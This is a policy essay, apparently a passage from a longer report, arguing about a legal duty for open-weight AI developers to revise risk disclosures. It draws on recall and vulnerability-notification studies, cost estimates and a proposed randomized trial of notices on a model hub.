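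Inference hosts could run the most useful experiment, because they can see which safeguards their customers switch on. A host could send half its customers a warning with general advice, and the other half a warning with a filter they could turn on with one click. This would leave no customer uninformed. After two weeks, the host would compare how many customers in each group had switched on a safeguard. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, about 290 customers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

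Such an experiment would still miss people who run downloaded copies. A researcher could recruit some of them and ask permission to check which version they run before and after a notice. Volunteers would probably be more careful than other deployers, so their response rate would be closer to an upper bound than to an average.

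## What a duty to update would cost and achieve

A duty to revise risk disclosures would probably change only a small share of the deployments at risk. It could still be worthwhile when the harm is severe, because a notice costs so little. Multiplying the steps that follow publication gives a rough estimate:

deployments changed = deployments affected × share reached × share of those who read × share of those who act

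Suppose 10,000 deployers each run a model with a newly discovered flaw. If a revised risk disclosure reaches 40% of them, half of those read it, and 30% of the readers act on it, then 600 deployers (10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 6%, change their deployments. These shares are invented, since nobody has measured them for open-weight models.

Security researchers have tested a similar kind of notice by scanning the internet for machines with a known flaw and writing to whoever runs them. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, reviewed 15 large efforts to report flaws to vendors or operators. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software that became public in 2014, one team found 588,686 vulnerable machines, sent notices covering 212,805 of them (36%), and recorded a fix rate of 57%. A 2016 campaign about other weaknesses had a fix rate of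 at most 18%. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) reports that 14% of notified open-source projects fixed a flaw and that many of the rest were unmaintained.

The illustration assumes that 15% of those reached will act (0.5 × 0.3), which is close to the two lower results. Even that may be too high, because a deployer often has to do more than install a patch.

### Which improvement helps most

Ten extra percentage points help most where the share is lowest, because they are a larger proportional increase there.

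| Improvement | Deployments changed |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Share who read rises from 50% to 60% | 720 |
| Share reached rises from 40% to 50% | 750 |
| Share who act rises from 30% to 40% | 800 |

Those ten points don't all cost the same. Getting more deployers to act may require a repaired model or a ready-made filter, while emailing people whose addresses the hub already has costs almost nothing. Reaching more people is therefore the sensible place to start, even though it comes second in the table.

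Product recalls suggest that direct contact can make a large difference. Registria (2018), a company that sells notification services, quotes US Consumer Product Safety Commission figures for recalls in 2013–2016. Consumers had 6% of products corrected when the recalling company only issued a press release, and 50% when it contacted buyers directly. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), written by the commission's own staff, also calls direct notice the most effective kind. Some of the gap may reflect the products' value, as with cars and toasters.

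Reaching more deployments also means reaching less attentive owners. If a notice reached another 4,000 deployments, but their owners were half as likely to read it and half as likely to act on it, it would change 150 more deployments instead of 600.

### When 6% is enough

Suppose the developer spends $20,000 testing the flaw and writing the notice. Each of the 2,000 readers spends an hour on the notice, and each of the 600 who act on it spends ten more hours. At $100 an hour for their time, the total cost is $820,000, of which the developer pays about 2%. Preventing a single $1 million data leak would cover that cost. If the flaw only causes mistakes that cost $1,000 each, the notice has to prevent 820 of them, which is more than one for every deployment it changes.

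A duty to update should therefore depend more on how severe the harm could be than on how many people are expected to act on the notice. A low response rate is a good reason not to send notices about minor flaws, but it doesn't justify withholding a notice about a flaw that could let a stranger empty a customer's account.

### The case for a duty

Without a duty to disclose, companies tend to publish good news about their products and keep quiet about bad news. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain that silence can hurt a company less than disclosing bad news would, because suspicious customers can't tell whether the company found a problem or never looked.

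This argument is somewhat weaker for open-weight models, because outsiders can test the weights. But a developer knows things that are hard to learn from the weights, such as what was in the training data, what its unpublished tests found, and what researchers have told it privately. If it finds a flaw while building its next model and discovers that the old one has it too, it may be the only organisation that knows.

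Outdated assurances can also do harm. A bank that reads in a model card that the model reliably ignores hidden instructions may skip its own test and end up worse off than if the card had not mentioned them. A duty to correct one's own false statements is the easiest to justify, because the developer created the false impression and can remove it with little effort.

Defenders such as hospital security teams benefit too, although the expression above leaves them out.

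### Objections and replies

A duty to update would burden small developers most relative to their size, because much of the cost of disclosure is fixed, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) point out in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up a programme to comply with a US law that requires hospitals to tell patients about their right to leave instructions for their future care. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model could not afford anything like that and might stop uploading.

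The law can exempt small developers, just as New York City's calorie-labelling rule applies only to chains of 15 or more restaurants. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for models well behind the best closed ones. Download counts are imperfect, but they would be a better threshold for this duty than training compute because the harm from an outdated card depends on how many people rely on it. The duty would also need a short list of subjects that every covered card must address, because a developer that had made no claims would otherwise have nothing to correct.

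The more troubling objection is that developers might stop looking for risks. Suppose a test costs $100,000. It has an 80% chance of a good result, which would bring in $200,000 of extra business, and a 20% chance of a bad one, which would cost the developer $500,000 if it became public.

| Rule | Expected gain from the result | Cost of the test | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer may keep a bad result secret | 0.8 × $200,000 = $160,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
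| The developer must publish every result | $160,000 − 0.2 × $500,000 = $60,000 | $100,000 | No |

The example leaves out the suspicion people may feel when a company discloses nothing, which Polinsky and Shavell include in their model. They find that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because compulsory disclosure makes better use of what companies know, but companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a similar effect in American colleges, which must by law publish crime statistics. A college that encourages students to report crimes will record more of them and look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

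The usual answer is to regulate testing as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. Open weights make this less of a problem because anyone with enough computing power can test a published AI model, whereas Polinsky and Shavell assume that only the company can discover how harmful its product is. A developer that refuses to test its model may therefore learn of a flaw from research published by others.

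The duty should therefore cover credible outside reports and set a deadline for the developer to reply. A dated report shows what the developer knew and when, which a regulator would otherwise struggle to prove. Somebody would still have to enforce the deadline. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that only 61% of companies running product recalls had filed more than three-quarters of their required monthly progress reports.

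Too many notices would make each one less effective. If frequent trivial warnings halved the share of people who read warnings at all, the next severe one would change 300 deployments instead of 600. Developers who fear punishment for leaving something out will be tempted to list everything. The law could limit direct notices to severe flaws and put the rest in a dated list on the model card.

Developers may also worry that a notice will be used in court as proof that they knew about a danger. A legislature could partly address this by providing that a prompt notice is not an admission of fault. Lawsuits would be a poor substitute for notices. Polinsky and Shavell show that disclosure rules stop mattering if companies must always pay for the harm their products cause, because customers who expect full compensation don't need the information. Victims of open-weight models can't expect full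 compensation, because they may never learn which model was involved, and Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for a harmful purpose.

Finally, a duty to update would not restrain people who intend misuse, and some notices would help them unless the law let developers withhold or delay the dangerous details. It would therefore be a mistake to present the duty as a remedy for deliberate misuse, or to accept it in exchange for weaker controls on release.

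### Does mandated disclosure fail?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider object more broadly that requiring one party to give another standard information almost never improves decisions. They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it honestly, and readers find, understand and use it, and that all of this rarely happens. They cite evidence that fewer than 1% of surveyed patients knew the official rating of their hospital or surgeon. Ben-Shahar (2014) later wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

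Part of the problem is the number of disclosures, any one of which might be useful if it were the only one. Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine a consumer who reads every disclosure he encounters in a day, from the warning on the toaster cord to the terms of a football league's website, and has time for little else.

Chae and colleagues reply that this evidence comes largely from rules meant to protect individual consumers, while model cards are for people with more technical skill. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. This clearly applies to an inference host that evaluates new models every week. It applies fairly well to a bank with its own machine-learning team, but hardly at all to a shopkeeper who installed a ready-made chatbot.

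Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will act on a warning, either. Doctors prescribe every day, yet in the best study of drug warnings, use of the drugs fell by only about 6% on average. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add in a footnote that continuing education for doctors also has a discouraging record. The reply by Chae and colleagues therefore shows that many deployers are able to act on a warning, but it doesn't show that they will.

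A stronger defence is that a good revision is much easier to use than a mortgage form. A borrower has to weigh a complicated, unfamiliar choice from scratch, while a deployer needs to know whether the notice applies to its system and what to change. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that very simple information can work, citing the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows, which seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to become cleaner. They also suggest advice, sensible defaults and bans on the most dangerous choices. A notice that recommends one setting, with a link to switch it on, is closer to advice than to the long forms they criticise.

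Disclosure may also change how the organisation making it behaves. Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that mandatory reporting can make a company review its own conduct. His examples include energy-efficiency labels, greenhouse gas reports and audited company accounts. He offers little measurement of their effects, so they work better as counterexamples to sweeping claims against disclosure than as proof that a new duty would work. Still, a developer that had to publish every severe flaw in its old models would have a reason to test the next one more carefully, even if few deployers read the notices.

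Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warn that lawmakers who have required disclosure may consider the problem solved. This is especially dangerous with open weights, because a legislature that adopts a duty to update instead of controls on release can't later apply those controls to models people have already downloaded.

### Stronger measures

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. No developer can switch off weights it has already published. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

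| Measure | Effect on new users | Effect once copies have spread |
|---|---|---|
| Revised disclosure | Informs those who read the card | Informs the deployers it reaches |
| Repaired version | Gives them a safer model | Helps only those who switch |
| Access gate | Screens them and records their contact details | Provides addresses for a notice, but restricts no existing copy |
| Removal from hubs | Makes the model harder to find | Leaves downloaded copies running |
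| Duties on hosts | Lets hosts filter or refuse requests | Protects the hosts' customers, but not people who run their own copies |
| Delayed or staged release | Allows more time to find and fix flaws | None |

Delaying release is the most powerful of these measures, and the only one that is useless after release. Tse and colleagues recommend full release only when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions. They would restrict or stage the release of riskier models and suspend the release of the most dangerous. If a model is found to belong in that last group only after publication, they say, only hubs, hosts and the rest of society can respond. But delay also makes researchers and defenders wait.

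Safeguards added before release can last longer than any notice. Tse and colleagues describe removing hazardous material from training data as one of the most durable defences available, because it is much harder to fine-tune a dangerous ability into a model that never learned it. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt, and filtering the data doesn't help with flaws that nobody foresaw, which are the usual subject of a revised disclosure.

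Hosts are the best point of control after release, especially for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them and most rent access. However, a well-funded attacker can avoid hosts, and regulators can't assume that hosts will act without being told to. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of companies that host websites, reports that many don't closely monitor abuse or make customers fix vulnerable sites, partly because they have so many customers. A useful duty would name a specific action and a deadline, such as installing the developer's filter within a week of a severe notice.

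If a hub removed a model, servers that download the weights each time they start would fail to start. Their owners would notice, but the failure might interrupt service to customers during working hours. Removal can also take down the page that carries the warning, so a hub that withdraws the files should keep the page online with an explanation and a link to a safer version.

Most of these measures also require a revised disclosure. A deployer has little reason to install a repaired version without knowing what was wrong with the old one, and a host can't filter for a weakness it doesn't know about.

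### A trial on a model hub

A hub could test whether direct notices are worth requiring. Chae and colleagues have called for controlled experiments on the behavior of people who build on models. The best test case would be a gated model whose developer is about to publish both a revision and a repaired version, because the hub would know who had downloaded the original.

The hub would randomly divide these downloaders into two groups. Both could see the changed model card, but only one would get an email describing the flaw and the remedy. After a month, the hub would count how many people in each group had downloaded the repaired version or a filter provided by the developer. It would also survey everyone about safeguards they had built themselves.

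Suppose 6% respond to the changed card alone, the same share as in the illustration, and 10% respond to the email. The email would have that effect if it raised the share reached from 40% to about 67% and changed nothing else. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.06)² ≈ 720.

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A popular gated model should easily have 1,440 identifiable downloaders.

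Similar trials have found much larger effects. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) studied 1,359 operators of German websites that were exposing private files or technical details. Within a month, 4.3% of those who received no notice had fixed the problem, compared with 39.3% of those who got an email and 64.3% of those who got a letter. But the researchers had looked up the addresses by hand. The operators could also fix the problem without breaking anything else, whereas few deployers can replace a model that easily.

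The wording and sender of a notice also affect how many people act on it. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020), 76.3% of website owners fixed a problem after legal researchers sent them a letter about compliance with the law, compared with 33.9% after computer scientists emailed them about privacy. The hub should therefore use the same sender and wording for everyone it emails, or randomize them too. If developers had a legal duty to send notices, mentioning that duty might raise the response.

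Any test of whether updated disclosures work needs a comparison group, because some deployers will upgrade for reasons unrelated to the flaw. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial on about 17,700 web domains hosting deceptive files. After notices went out, 29.6% of the files on notified domains disappeared, but so did 6.1% of those on domains that received no notice.

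The hub should assign whole organisations, rather than individual accounts, to each group, because an engineer who got the email might warn a colleague who didn't, which would shrink the difference between the groups. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) raises the same problem for companies that do business with each other. If everyone in an organisation responded alike, the hub would need about 720 organisations in each group, however many accounts they had.

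The hub would also have to decide how long it could fairly wait before emailing the second group. Maass, Clement and Hollick emailed their comparison group after a month. A month's delay would be acceptable for a moderate flaw, since many developers now do no more than edit the card. For a flaw that could seriously hurt people within days, the hub should email everyone at once and randomise only the wording.

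Even a well-run trial would cover only people on the download gate's list, which leaves out most people who run a derivative or rent the model from a host. Those left out are harder to reach, so the trial would probably overstate the response across all deployments.

The count of downloads would include some people who never install the repaired version and miss others who respond by dropping the model or moving to a competitor's. The survey could find some of these deployers, but only if they answered it.

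A trial with one notice also can't show how people would respond to the tenth, and it would be far too small to measure harm. If the flaw caused one serious incident a year per 1,000 deployments, a month-long trial with 1,440 deployments would have about a 1-in-9 chance of including even one.
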